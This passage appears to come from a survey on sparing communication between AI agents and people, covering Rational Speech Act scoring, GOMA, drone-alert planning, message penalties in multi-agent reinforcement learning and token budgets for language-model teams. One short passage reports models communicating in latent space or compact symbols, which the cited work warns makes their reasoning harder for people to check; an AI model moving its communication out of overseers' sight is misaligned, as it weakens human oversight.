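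The maps changed between conversations, so these speakers had no repeated figure whose description they could shorten, and the study doesn't contradict the tangram result on that point. If people sometimes save their own effort by leaving work to their partner, an assistant designed only to keep its own messages short could likewise leave work to a nurse.

People still shorten their descriptions in newer versions of the experiment. In the data behind *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), directors describing pictures of baskets went from about 40 words to 15 over four rounds. AI models that read images and text are worse at this. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a four-round basket task by text chat, with people or OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in each role. With each round, pairs of people used about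 75 fewer words and their accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Pairs of AI agents did not reliably use fewer words, and their accuracy fell by about 5 points a round.

When GPT-5.2 directed a human matcher, its descriptions shrank about as fast as people's did, but accuracy fell by 15 points a round. It also reused fewer of its own earlier words each time. A shorter phrase works because the listener has already accepted it, so a speaker who shortens by switching to new words loses that common ground. Zeng and colleagues ran the model at its lowest reasoning setting to keep its replies quick, and a newer or slower model might do better.

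### Trading clarity against length

The Rational Speech Act model turns the choice between a short message and a clear one into a calculation. The speaker imagines a listener, works out how likely that listener is to recover the intended meaning from each possible message, and subtracts a cost for the message:

*U*(*u*) = ln *L*(*m* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)

Here *m* is the meaning the speaker wants to convey and *u* is a possible message. *L*(*m* | *u*) is the probability that the listener takes *u* to mean *m*, and *C*(*u*) is the cost of the message, which usually rises with its length. The logarithm is 0 if the listener is sure to understand and becomes more negative as understanding becomes less likely. *From partners to populations* (2021) gives a version with weights for the relative importance of clarity and cost.

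Suppose both of the nurse's patients are now on infusions and the bag in room B is running low. The robot can say "Infusion low" or "Infusion low in room B". If each word costs 0.1, the first message costs 0.2 and the second costs 0.5. The nurse will certainly understand the second, but the first works only if the nurse already expects the problem to be in room B.

| Nurse's prior belief that it would be room B | Score of "Infusion low" | Score of "Infusion low in room B" |
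|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 − 0.2 = −0.89 | −0.50 |
| 74% | −0.30 − 0.2 = −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 90% | −0.11 − 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.50 |

The robot should name the room unless the nurse is at least 74% sure of it already.

The model is also meant to describe people, who don't always pick the best message. It therefore gives each message a probability proportional to *e*^(*αU*), where a larger *α* means a more consistent speaker. In the first row of the table, a speaker names the room about 60% of the time with *α* = 1 and about 88% with *α* = 5.

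Listeners can reason about speakers in the same way. Suppose the nurse is 80% sure that any low infusion will be in room B, and the robot knows this. The robot will then say "Infusion low" for room B and name the room only for room A. A nurse who knows how the robot chooses can be certain that the short message means room B, because the robot would have named room A if the low infusion were there. Bob drew the same kind of conclusion from Alice's silence.

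The basic model leaves out several things that matter to a team. It starts from a meaning the speaker has already decided to convey, so the robot can't use it to decide whether the infusion is worth mentioning. It scores a misunderstanding about an infusion the same as one about a spare pillow, whereas a value-of-information calculation would weigh them differently. Its cost term usually covers the length of a message but not the harm of an interruption. Frank and Goodman's early version had no cost term because they assumed that all messages had the same cost, as *When redundancy is useful* (2019) explains. Researchers can add other goals to the score. For example, *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes speakers who balance being truthful about someone's haircut against being kind.

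### Telling people what would change their plans

A method called GOMA, short for Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment, deals with the question of which facts to mention. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, designed it for an assistant that shares a kitchen or a home with a person when each can see only part of it. There are far too many facts for the assistant to report them all, so it looks for those that would change what the person is about to do. At each step, the assistant does the following:

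- It estimates the person's goal from what they have done and said, using a language model.
- It estimates what they believe about where things are, by simulating what they could have seen.
- It uses a planning program to predict what they will do next, as a probability for each action.
- For each fact it is sure of, it predicts what they would do if they also knew that fact.
- It measures how different the two predictions are and subtracts a fixed cost, *C*.

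Silence scores zero, so the assistant sends the highest-scoring message only if its score is above zero. It scores questions the same way, by working out how much its own plan would change if it learned something the person probably knows.

The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all actions of

*p*(after) × ln(*p*(after) ÷ *p*(before))

Suppose a person is setting the table and looking for plates. The assistant has seen them on the coffee table, but the person will most likely look in the fridge or the cabinet.

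| Where the person goes next | Before the message | After the message | Contribution to the divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 0.5 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Cabinet | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Table | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.98 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 1.76 |

If a message costs 1, telling the person scores 0.76, so the assistant speaks. If the person had already been 80% likely to go to the table and 10% likely to go to each of the other places, the message's divergence would be only 0.04, and the assistant would keep quiet. It would also keep quiet about the wine glasses if the person needed only plates, because knowing about them would not change where the person went.

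### Where a change of plan misleads

Ying and colleagues use the divergence as a proxy because it is hard to estimate directly how a message will affect the whole task. The proxy can overestimate or underestimate a message's benefit, because the size of a change in someone's plan doesn't determine how much the change helps.

Suppose the person wants a glass, and there is one in the cabinet and another on the table, equally close. They are 90% likely to go to the cabinet, but if told about the glass on the table, they are 90% likely to go to the table instead. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, which is again about 1.76, so the assistant sends the message, even though the person would have found a glass just as quickly without it.

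Now suppose the person is cooking for a guest with a nut allergy and has a 5% chance of reaching for a sauce that contains nuts. A warning would cut this chance to zero. The divergence is ln(1 ÷ 0.95), or about 0.05, so an assistant that speaks only when the divergence is above 1 says nothing. The table compares the three messages, assuming that looking for the plates in the wrong place loses 4 points and serving the nuts loses 100.

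| Message | Divergence | Points gained |
|---|---|---|
| "The plates are on the table" | 1.76 | 3.2 |
| "There's a glass on the table" | 1.76 | 0 |
| "That sauce has nuts in it" | 0.05 | 5 |

The measure works best when all mistakes are about equally serious, as when someone opens the wrong cupboard. It works poorly when rare mistakes are serious, because it reflects how often people would act differently but not what would happen if they didn't. An assistant could avoid this by multiplying each change in probability by what the action gains or loses, but it would then have to estimate those gains and losses, which Ying and colleagues wanted to avoid.

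The fixed cost is another simplification, since it doesn't change with how busy the person is or, unlike CommPlan's cost, with how recently the assistant last spoke. It is also measured in the same units as the divergence, so a designer can't set it by timing how long a message takes.

### GOMA in the kitchen and the home

Ying and colleagues tested the method in a version of *Overcooked*, a cooking game, in which the assistant and a simulated person worked in separate rooms. Hot food cooled as it sat, so neither should finish a burger long before the other had cooked the potatoes. The researchers ran each of four recipes ten times. The total cost was the number of steps the meal took, plus one for each message and a penalty for cold food.

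GOMA had an average total cost of 58.06, compared with 65.05 for an assistant that never spoke. An assistant that reported every finished subtask and regularly asked about the person's progress did worst, at 72.0, because its updates added more to the team's total cost than they saved.

Ying and colleagues set a penalty of one step per message, but GOMA's lead over the silent assistant doesn't depend on that exact figure. Its meals took 46.76 steps and had a cold-food penalty of 7.85, and the rest of its total comes to about 3.5 messages per meal. With the same messages, the penalty for each would have to rise to about three steps before the silent assistant did as well. The simulated person could not lose concentration, though, so the experiment can't show how much a message hinders someone who is cooking.

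The household tests took place in a simulator called VirtualHome, where the team laid tables, loaded dishwashers and put groceries away. One rival assistant shared facts at random about objects the person didn't know about. Another, CoELA, ran on a language model and mostly reported on its own search. If asked to help find a fork, it would later say it had found one, but it did not mention objects it had seen that the person was looking for. With a simulated person, the random assistant sent 5.4 messages per task and did slightly better than a silent one because it occasionally said something useful.

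With 12 real people, the random assistant did no better than the silent one. Participants stopped paying attention to it after it made too many irrelevant remarks. Irrelevant messages therefore took time to read and also made people likely to miss useful ones later. None of the cost terms in these models includes this second effect.

Participants finished fastest with GOMA and rated it best on all four questions, including whether it talked more than necessary. They also thought that GOMA understood their goal and that CoELA did not, although both assistants inferred the goal by the same method. People could judge an assistant's understanding only by what it told them. The trial was small, with each person using each assistant once, and the language-model rival dates from 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how current models would compare.

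### Fitting a sequence of alerts to the operator

GOMA is myopic, which matters when several things go wrong at once, because a long message about the first can delay news of the second. *Planning Ahead with RSA* (Das, Duff and colleagues, 2026) extends the Rational Speech Act model to deal with this. Its example is an operator watching four drones, each with six readings, such as battery, altitude and wind speed.

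In a scene of seven time steps, the assistant can beep (one step), give a partial alert such as "Battery" (two steps) or give a full alert such as "Drone 1 battery" (three steps). It can't send another alert while it speaks, and in the model the operator's attention is taken until the message ends.

The assistant predicts how each alert would change the operator's beliefs. It first estimates how likely the operator is to attend to each reading after hearing the alert, given what they already expect. The new belief is then a mixture of the truth and the old belief, weighted by that likelihood. For example, suppose the operator thinks there is a 20% chance that drone 1's battery is low, when in fact it is. An alert that makes them 70% likely to attend to that reading raises the belief to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. At every step, each dangerous reading adds to the score the probability that the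 operator assigns to its true value. Earlier alerts score more because the operator is right for longer. The assistant searches the possible sequences of alerts for the seven steps and picks the one with the highest total.

In one scene, drone 1's battery ran low at step 1, and drone 2 had trouble with its rotor at step 2, its altitude at step 3 and a no-fly zone at step 4. The operator knew more about the battery and altitude problems than about the rotor problem. The table compares the full planner with a simpler version that picked the best alert at each moment and treated all operators alike.

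| Version | Steps 1–3 | Steps 4–7 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | "Drone 1 battery" | "Drone 2 altitude", then a beep | 13.74 |
| Full planner | "Battery" (steps 1–2), start of "Drone 2 rotor" | Rest of "Drone 2 rotor", then "Altitude" | 19.08 |

The full planner saved time on the problems the operator could identify from one word and used it to talk about the rotor, which the simple version never mentioned. In another scene, four readings became dangerous together at step 3. The simple version said nothing until then and scored 5.29, while the full planner warned about one of the readings during the earlier steps and scored 11.24.

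Across 800 simulated scenes, the full planner scored higher than versions that lacked planning, knowledge of the operator, or both. Planning helped somewhat more than knowledge of the operator, and each helped more when the other was present. The full planner's advantage was largest when there were many problems or they arrived close together. It was also the fastest to raise problems that the operator did not expect.

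Das, Duff and colleagues did not test the planner on people in this study. They also assumed that the assistant knew exactly what the operator was aware of and what would go wrong next. The assistant could give the early warning about the four readings only because it foresaw the trouble and could use the quiet steps to prepare for it. The simulated operators also interpreted every short alert as the planner predicted, but real operators may not.

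### Whether people fill in what a machine leaves out

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) later tested the same planner with 114 people in *Must AI Spell It Out?*. Participants watched a grid of 24 changing numbers for about 17 seconds at a time and clicked on any that became dangerous. Half worked with the planner, and the other half with an assistant that announced problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of speaking time. Before each of the 20 scenes, a briefing told participants about either 75% or 30% of the coming problems. The table shows the percentage of problems they caught.

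| Share of problems in the briefing | Planner | Full alerts in order |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.7 | 82.4 |
| 30% | 86.0 | 74.5 |
| All scenes | 85.8 | 78.5 |

The planner's advantage was reliable only when people had been told little. In the simulations, by contrast, modelling the operator's beliefs had helped most when the operator already knew a lot. A likely reason is that well-briefed participants could find many problems without help, so even a wasteful assistant did them little harm. Those who knew less depended on the alerts, and the assistant that gave full alerts often ran out of time before reaching the problems they didn't know about.

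People understood the short alerts well. Someone who went only by the words "battery low" would have clicked a correct number first 29% of the time, but participants did so 93% of the time. By the end of a scene, they had found the problem after 95.3% of short alerts and 97.9% of full ones. A short alert took 1.7 seconds to say and a full one took 2.8. After a short alert ended, people needed 0.6 seconds longer to work out what it meant than after a full one, but they still clicked about half a second earlier because the alert itself was shorter.

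This was not obvious in advance. Das, Demberg and Feit cite an experiment in which people were less willing to look for an implied meaning in an ambiguous message when they believed ChatGPT, rather than a person, had written it. In the drone task, participants knew the assistant had received the same briefing, so they may have been more willing to assume it was relying on what they knew.

Over the 20 scenes, the planner sent 49 messages and the other assistant sent 40, and the planner spoke for about 5% longer. It made a difference mainly by talking about different things. It mentioned 94% of the problems that were missing from the briefings, compared with 38% for the other assistant. For the problems that arose latest in a scene, the planner sent alerts about 83% and participants caught 90%. The other assistant sent no alerts about these problems, and participants caught 47%.

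Das, Demberg and Feit point out that the planner differed from the system it was compared with in what it mentioned, when, and in how much detail, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the short wording contributed. An assistant that gave only full alerts but left out problems already covered in the briefing might have done nearly as well, though it would still need to know what was in the briefing.

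Participants called the planner helpful after 93% of scenes and the other assistant helpful after 84%, and they did not find the task more demanding or frustrating with the planner. One participant complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down". When participants reported after each scene which readings had become dangerous, those with the planner were no more accurate than the others. A short alert may be enough for someone who has to act at once but not for someone who has to hand the work over to a colleague an hour later.

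The planner also had accurate information about what each participant expected, because the researchers had written the briefings. A robot on a ward would not have this. Suppose the robot estimates that the nurse is 90% sure any low infusion is in room B, and so says only "Infusion low", which saves three words. If the nurse considers the two rooms equally likely, they will go to the wrong one half the time. Das, Demberg and Feit propose a further study in which the assistant's estimate of the listener is sometimes wrong, to find out how wrong it can be before people stop recovering the meaning.

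## Training agents to communicate sparingly

The planners described so far need someone to supply a model of the task, the teammate and the cost of speaking. Agents can instead learn a communication policy, including what to say, by trial and reward, a method called reinforcement learning. A team attempts a task many thousands of times, and the training program adjusts the agents' neural networks to make choices that led to more reward more likely. Agents have no reason to keep messages few or short if sending them doesn't reduce the reward, so researchers penalize or limit communication during training.

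### A price, a cap or a limit on information

Learning agents usually send one another symbols or lists of numbers, not words. These messages acquire meaning only as the listener learns to act on them.

The simplest way to make agents sparing is to charge for each message. Vijay, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to

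maximise E[ Σ (*r*ₜ − *λg*ₜ) ]

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *g*ₜ is 1 if the agent sends a message and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the price.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Event-Triggered Communication Network with Limited-Bandwidth Constraint for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the capacity of a radio link. They work out how often agents can send without overloading it and use the result as a cap, *C*. Leaving out a discount on later steps, the problem is to

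maximise E[ Σ *r*ₜ ] subject to E[ Σ *g*ₜ ] ≤ *C*

To solve it, they turn the cap into a price. They add *λ*(*C* − Σ *g*ₜ) to the reward, which gives

E[ Σ (*r*ₜ − *λg*ₜ) ] + *λC*

The last term is the same whatever the agents do, so for any given *λ* the agents face the same problem as before. The program then adjusts the price as training goes on:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η* (messages sent − *C*))

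Here *η* is a small step size. The price rises while the agents send too much and falls when they are under the cap.

Suppose four possible messages would add 5, 3, 2 and 0.5 points to a team's result. A team with a cap of two messages should send the two most valuable, and so should a team that loses between 2 and 3 points for each message it sends. If an emergency raises the values to 9, 7, 6 and 1, the team with the penalty will send three messages, while the capped team will still send two. A penalty makes more sense when each message takes a known amount of someone's time, and a cap makes more sense when a channel fails if overloaded.

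Researchers can also limit how much each message conveys. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Efficient Multi-agent Communication*, do this with a method called IMAC:

maximise E[ Σ *r*ₜ ] subject to *I*(*H*; *M*) ≤ *I*꜀

*H* is what the agent has seen and heard, *M* is its message, and *I*(*H*; *M*) is the information the message carries about *H*. If a nurse is equally likely to go to any of four rooms, two on each side, a message that names the room carries 2 bits, one that says only "left" or "right" carries 1, and one that is always the same carries none. The limit on this information can also be written as a penalty, so that the agents maximise E[ Σ *r*ₜ ] − *βI*(*H*; *M*). The information is hard to calculate, so Wang and colleagues instead penalise the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the message given *H* and a fixed bell curve. This divergence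 is never smaller than the information, so keeping it low keeps the information low.

Hu and colleagues object that such agents still transmit at every step, even when nothing has changed. The parts of an IMAC message are also in no particular order, so a weak link that cuts the message short may lose the most useful part. *Attention-based Hierarchical Variational Information Bottleneck for Robust Multi-Agent Communication under Variable Bandwidth* (2026) describes a method that generates the parts in sequence and trains the agents so that the beginning of a message is useful on its own.

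### Opening and closing the channel

An agent that can stay silent needs a gate, a small network that decides at each step whether its message goes out. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, built an early example called IC3Net. Each agent has a memory, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen and heard, and the following happens at each step:

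- The gate reads the memory and gives a probability of opening the channel, such as 70%. A random draw then settles whether it opens.
- If the channel opens, the agent's memory goes out as its message. If not, the other agents receive zeros in its place.
- Each agent receives the average of its teammates' messages, rescaled by another part of the network.
- The agent combines this average with its new observation, updates its memory and acts.

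Suppose an agent receives the average of its two teammates' messages, which are the numbers 0.8 and 0.4. If both channels are open, it receives 0.6. If the second teammate closes its channel, that message counts as zero and the agent receives 0.4. The agent can't tell from the average who was silent.

The program trains the content of the messages and the gate in different ways. Messages are numbers that vary smoothly, so the program can calculate how a small change in one would have affected the listener's action and adjust the speaker accordingly. A gate is either open or closed, so the program instead makes opening more likely when more reward than usual followed an opening.

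Singh and colleagues tested IC3Net, which gives each agent a gate that opens or closes its communication channel, on agents searching a grid for a target. When the agents competed, each got less reward if others also reached the target, and they learned to go silent once they had arrived. When they cooperated, they kept their gates open almost all the time. Singh and colleagues suggest fixing the gate open for cooperative teams to speed up training, and they did so in a task where cars had to cross a junction without seeing one another. The gate lets cooperating agents stay silent, but they have no reason to unless communicating reduces their reward.

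Vijay and colleagues confirmed this with a game for five agents. One agent knew which of 20 actions would score a point. That action stayed the same for all 20 steps, so the agent needed to tell the others only once. With a gate but no penalty for sending messages, it sent 64 out of a possible 76, counting each recipient separately. The others had nothing to report but sent 46 each. With a penalty of 0.1 per message, the informed agent sent about 6 and the others sent none. The others' average score fell from 18.1 to 17.1 out of 20, which is within the variation between training runs.

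Teams perform badly when the penalty for communicating is too high. In a harder version of the search task with ten agents, a team that always communicated succeeded in 81% of attempts. A team trained with a penalty of 0.001 sent about a quarter as many messages and succeeded in 83%, while a team trained with a penalty of 0.01 sent hardly any and succeeded in 21%.

*Learning to Schedule Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Moon et al., 2019) presents SchedNet, an early example of a strict cap, which lets only a fixed number of agents speak at each step, as when robots share a radio channel. Each agent uses a neural network to give its own observation a weight, and the agents with the highest weights speak. In one test, four agents hunted a moving target and only one could speak at each step. One agent could see further than the rest, and it spoke 14 times in 25 steps,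 while the others spoke three or four times each. The team did 43% better than one whose members took turns, though not as well as one with no limit. However, someone speaks at every step, even if nobody has new information.

Agents can sometimes communicate less without a learned gate. Vijay and colleagues also tested a task in which two agents each had to reach a destination that only the other could see and that sometimes moved. They compared their agents, which were penalized for communicating, with agents that sent messages at random and with Hu and colleagues' published result.

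| Policy | Steps to finish | How often an agent sent a message |
|---|---|---|
| Always send | 14.8 | 100% |
| Random | 18.7 | 50% |
| Cap (Hu and colleagues) | 16.5 | 46% |
| Random | 22.2 | 30% |
| Price of 0.2 | 16.4 | 29% |
| Price of 0.4 | 17.9 | 16% |
| Random | 29.4 | 15% |

Agents that dropped half their messages at random needed about four more steps than agents that sent them all. As messages became rarer, it mattered much more which ones the agents sent.

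In both Hu's and Vijay's systems, a listener that receives no message can keep using the last one it received. Silence then means roughly "nothing important has changed", much as Bob could take Alice's silence to mean the shopping was going well. When Hu and colleagues removed this feature, their agents went back to sending messages almost all the time.

### Why a price can teach silence

Penalizing messages from the start of training can stop agents from learning to communicate. Suppose a message would earn a team 3 points if the listener understood it, and the penalty for sending it is 0.1. At first the message's content is random and the listener has not learned to use it, so sending it only loses the team 0.1 points. The gate learns to close, the listener then receives no messages to learn from, and the team never learns to earn the 3 points.

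Vijay and colleagues avoid this by penalizing messages in only half of the training attempts. The agents receive a signal showing which kind of attempt they are in, so they can keep talking in the attempts without the penalty and learn what messages mean. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, train agents in stages. The gate is always open at first, then the agents get a reward for communicating, and they are steered towards a message budget only after they do the task well.

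*Over-communicate no more* (Kalinowska, Davoodi and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of pushing agents to send fewer messages in a simple maze. A speaker that could see the whole maze guided a listener that could see little or none of it, and both earned 1 point if the listener reached the target. With a fixed penalty for each message, few pairs learned to reach the target reliably. When the penalty started at zero and rose, pairs learned the task but kept communicating almost as much as before. They seemed unlikely to change their code after finding one that worked.

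In the most successful method, the listener received a message only if it stood still for a step to ask for one, and there was no explicit penalty for communicating. Listeners that could see a little way ahead learned to ask about 2.06 times per attempt, close to the ideal of two, and mostly at the two junctions. In some other mazes, they took slightly longer routes than pairs that communicated all the time.

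The training program discounted the reward by 1% for each step of delay, so losing a step to ask a question took away about 0.01 points, the same as the smallest fixed penalty. The results probably differed because the two penalties took effect at different times. Early in training, a listener that won't reach the target anyway loses nothing by standing still, so it can ask freely. Questions start to reduce its reward only as the pair gets better at the task, whereas a fixed penalty applies from the first attempt.

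### Which message earned the reward

If five agents each make a choice at each of 20 steps and the team then gets a single reward, the training program has to divide the credit among 100 choices. A useful message may get no credit because a teammate later made a mistake, and a useless one may get credit because the team won anyway. If there is also a penalty for sending messages, an agent whose useful messages get no credit learns to withhold something its team needs.

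One remedy is to reward agents individually. In a medium-sized version of the junction task, cars trained by Singh and colleagues succeeded 89% of the time with individual rewards, compared with 54% for an earlier system that rewarded the team as a whole. The cars' communication gates were open throughout, so the improvement came from better use of the reward rather than from communicating less.

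*When to Communicate* (2026) reports that IC3Net's gate still behaves erratically during training, because it learns only from the reward and has no measure of whether agents disagree. The paper proposes letting agents communicate according to how far their beliefs differ.

### Codes that people can't read

Agents that develop their own code have no reason to make it clear to anyone else. In Kalinowska and colleagues' maze, one pair used the same symbol to mean "move up" in a corridor and "move right" at a junction. This worked because the speaker knew where the listener was, but a person who saw only the symbols could not have understood the messages.

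Language models can also communicate or reason without ordinary words. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), models sent each other their internal states, compressed to the size of as few as eight tokens, which made communication up to 24 times faster. *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), which has models reason in compact symbols, warns that people may find it harder to check what the models are doing.

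Karten and colleagues tried to make a learned code easier for people to use by giving agents a small set of fixed messages. To report a position on a grid of 81 squares, the agents settled on nine messages, each for a different patch, with similar messages for nearby patches. In an experiment, 76 people each worked with an agent to find a lost child on the grid. Teams that used this code took 12.7 steps on average, compared with 13.6 for teams with arbitrary codes. The code helped when the person played the child and chose which message to send, but made no reliable difference when the person played the parent and had to interpret the messages.

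### How often agents should message a human driver

Karten and colleagues then tested how often the agents should communicate with a person. They trained three sets of agents on the junction task, with message budgets of 100%, 50% and 30% of steps. When the agents worked only with each other, they succeeded 95.9%, 94.7% and 93.1% of the time, respectively, so communicating less lowered their success rate only slightly.

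The human experiment had 126 participants, recruited online, after 16 others were removed for not finishing. They were divided into three groups, one for each message budget. Each person drove one car through a junction 20 times among five to nine cars controlled by agents. The person could not see the other cars and could only go or brake. Software turned the agents' messages into warning triangles on the screen, which marked where another car might be. It also handled any messages from the person's car, so participants did not have to write any.

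Karten and colleagues measured how often the person got through without a collision and how far they got. They also measured how long the person took to choose each action, as a sign of cognitive load.

| Message budget | Trips without a collision | Average progress | Time to choose an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 74.6% | 11.23 | 1.12 s |
| 50% | 80.1% | 11.74 | 0.98 s |
| 30% | 79.1% | 11.57 | 1.16 s |

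People did best with the intermediate budget of 50%, and they reacted significantly faster with it than with either of the other budgets. Success differed significantly across the three groups (*p* = .026), and both sparser groups got significantly further than the group with constant messages. Karten and colleagues suggest that frequent messages overload people and that messages that are too rare are hard to remember.

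The study gives better evidence against constant messages than for 50% as the ideal. The success rates at 50% and 30% differ by only one percentage point, which chance could easily produce with about 800 trips in each group. The statistical tests treated all 2,408 trips as independent, although each person made about 20 of them. A few good or bad drivers could therefore affect a group's result more than the *p*-values allow for.

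The three groups also drove among different agents. Each set was trained separately, so its cars may have moved differently and its messages may have been more or less precise. These differences could explain some of the difference in collisions. An experiment that used the same agents and hid some of their messages would isolate the effect of the number of messages.

Reaction time is an indirect measure of load. Someone may hesitate because the screen is crowded or because it shows too little information, and those problems need opposite solutions. Karten and colleagues did not ask participants how demanding they found the task or give them a second task to measure their spare attention. Participants also drove on a screen and saw messages that software had already turned into pictures. The best frequency of messages may be quite different for a nurse who has to understand spoken sentences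 while counting tablets.

### Training language models to say less

Agents built on language models already share a language, so a penalty on messages is less likely to stop them from learning to communicate. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model based on Google's Gemma 3 to shorten its descriptions as people do in the tangram experiment. The model had to describe one of four pictures so that a listener could pick it out, and each picture came up several times.

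In training, the model wrote four descriptions at each turn, and a second model guessed the picture from each of them. If the descriptions had 12, 9, 7 and 3 words and only the 3-word one failed, the program taught the first model to prefer the 7-word description, the shortest one that worked, to the other three. Vaduguru and colleagues chose this ranking because a single score that combines success and length is hard to tune.

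The trained model was tested with human listeners and pictures it had not seen. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The training had to target both success and brevity. A model trained only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer over a game, and one trained only for brevity wrote shorter messages but was worse at getting its meaning across.

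Other researchers penalize the messages of whole teams. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trains agents to choose whom to communicate with in each round. Its reward weighs accuracy against token use, measured as a share of 10,000 tokens and capped at 1, so a team gets no further penalty for tokens beyond the first 10,000. An earlier system, Optima, trains agents jointly on success, token use and the readability of their messages, according to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026).

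*Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) reports that Optima saves up to 88.5% of tokens on mathematical reasoning. It also cites S²-MAD, which lets only new information through in debates between agents and so uses up to 94.5% fewer tokens. These savings are so large partly because the original teams repeated themselves so much, as did the agents that could drop half their messages at random.

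Caps on tokens can produce prices too. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), agents bid for the right to speak, and an auction picks the set of messages with the highest total value that fits the round's token budget. Suppose the budget is 300 tokens. Agent A offers a 200-token message worth 6 points, B a 100-token message worth 3 and C a 200-token message worth 5. A and B win, with a total of 9. Without A, B and C would have spoken, for a total of 8. With A, the others contribute only 3, so A pays the difference of 5. B pays nothing, because its message displaces no one else's. Under this rule, an agent can't gain by exaggerating its message's value. When the budget runs low, the system shortens messages or silences agents.

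A budget can also be too tight. *TeamGym* (2026) tested teams in which each agent had only part of the information, and varied the limits on private notes, messages and how much new conversation agents could read. Of the three, the message limit was most strongly related to success.

Estimating how much a particular message contributed to a team's result remains difficult, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, finds that few methods do it. *Turning Multi-Agent Communication into Token-Level Credit with On Policy Self Distillation* (2026) proposes scoring each token in a message. It compares the probability a model gives each token it wrote with the probability it would give if it had already read the later conversation.

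In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, Turkcan (2026) gives credit for a message by checking whether it changed a listener's answer. Each agent attempts a mathematics problem and estimates how likely its answer is to be right. The most confident agent writes one hint of at most 112 tokens. Agents that are less than 50% confident read the hint and try again, keeping the new answer only if they are more confident in it. The team then takes a vote weighted by confidence.

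In training, each listener's new answer after a hint scores +1 if it corrects a mistake, −1 if it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The hint's score is the average across listeners. If a hint corrects two listeners and misleads a third, it scores (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 1/3. An agent can therefore get credit for a good hint even if the team's final vote is wrong.

This team, made up of 32 copies of a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, solved 70.5% of a set of school mathematics problems. A team that used the same confidence-weighted vote without hints solved 65.5%, and one whose agents had not been trained to write hints solved 68.0%. A simple majority vote solved 56.8%, so most of the improvement over it came from weighting the votes by confidence, not from communication.

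### New partners and new tasks

Some evidence suggests that agents can use what they have learned with new partners. Turkcan trained agents in teams of at most eight and tested them in teams of 32. Without further training, teams of eight that mixed models of different sizes solved 80.8% of problems, compared with 71.7% for a majority vote. However, all the models came from the same family, and each had already learned to give and use hints. Vaduguru and colleagues' result is stronger evidence, because their speaker practised only with another model and then communicated efficiently with people.

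Ordinary language probably helps agents work with new partners, who can understand a short hint in English but not a list of numbers whose meaning only the original team has learned. This is a reason to accept somewhat longer messages if the agents will work with strangers.

The evidence is much weaker for new tasks. Vaduguru and colleagues prepared separate speakers for photographs and tangrams, and Turkcan trained the confidence estimates separately for each model and set of problems. Neither experiment tested whether an agent that has learned to be brief about pictures or mathematics can also choose what to leave out when it plans a delivery.

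Turkcan also trained agents on two kinds of task, and the value of messages varied between them. In simulated traffic control, where each junction saw only its own camera, warnings about blocked roads cut delays by about 24 seconds per person in the worst cases. In two settings where agents moved around a grid and could already see what they needed, messages made no detectable difference. Similarly, *What Should Agents Say?* compared teams whose members held different pieces of evidence with teams that passed work along a chain, and found no single message policy that was best for both. A team that moves to a new task may therefore need a new penalty per message or a new message budget, and should first check what each agent can find out for itself.

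## When AI assistants should question or interrupt their users

A customer asks a shop's AI assistant to exchange a pair of shoes for a larger size, and the assistant finds that the larger size has sold out in that colour. It can ask whether another colour would do, search the customer's past orders for clues, or guess and send the closest match. It can also mention something the customer hasn't raised, such as that the deadline for returns is tomorrow. An assistant writing a program faces the same choice many times an hour.

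Whether an assistant should ask a question depends largely on who has the missing information. A shopping assistant should look up the delivery address in the shop's records rather than take the customer's time with a question. Only the customer knows whether they would wear brown shoes, so there the assistant has to ask or guess. It may as well guess if a mistake is easy to undo, as when it lists black shoes first in search results, but it should ask before charging the customer's card. Volunteering information makes sense when the user has no reason to ask for it, as when a nurse doesn't know that the infusion bags have run out.

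### Too many questions and too few

Current assistants make both mistakes. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (October 2026), Zhang tested eight language models as customer-service agents. On telephone support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher, out of 100, than when it couldn't ask any. GPT-6-Astra gained 31.9 points with 1.6 questions, taking much less of the customer's time.

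In online shopping, the larger problem was that the agents failed to learn most of the shoppers' requirements. The simulated shoppers had an average of 7.1 requirements each, such as a size or a maximum price, that they would reveal only if asked. Agents that could ask unlimited questions learned 31.1% of these, or about two, before choosing a product.

Studies from 2025 also found problems with both too few questions and too many interruptions. In Cemri and colleagues' study of failing teams of AI agents, some agents went ahead without asking for a clarification they needed. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025), people used only 53.3% of a programming assistant's 398 unprompted messages and actions.

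An assistant can ask an unnecessary question and miss a necessary one in the same conversation. For example, it might ask a customer to confirm their only order but never ask how much they are willing to spend. Telling it to ask more or less often won't fix this, because the problem is partly which questions it asks.

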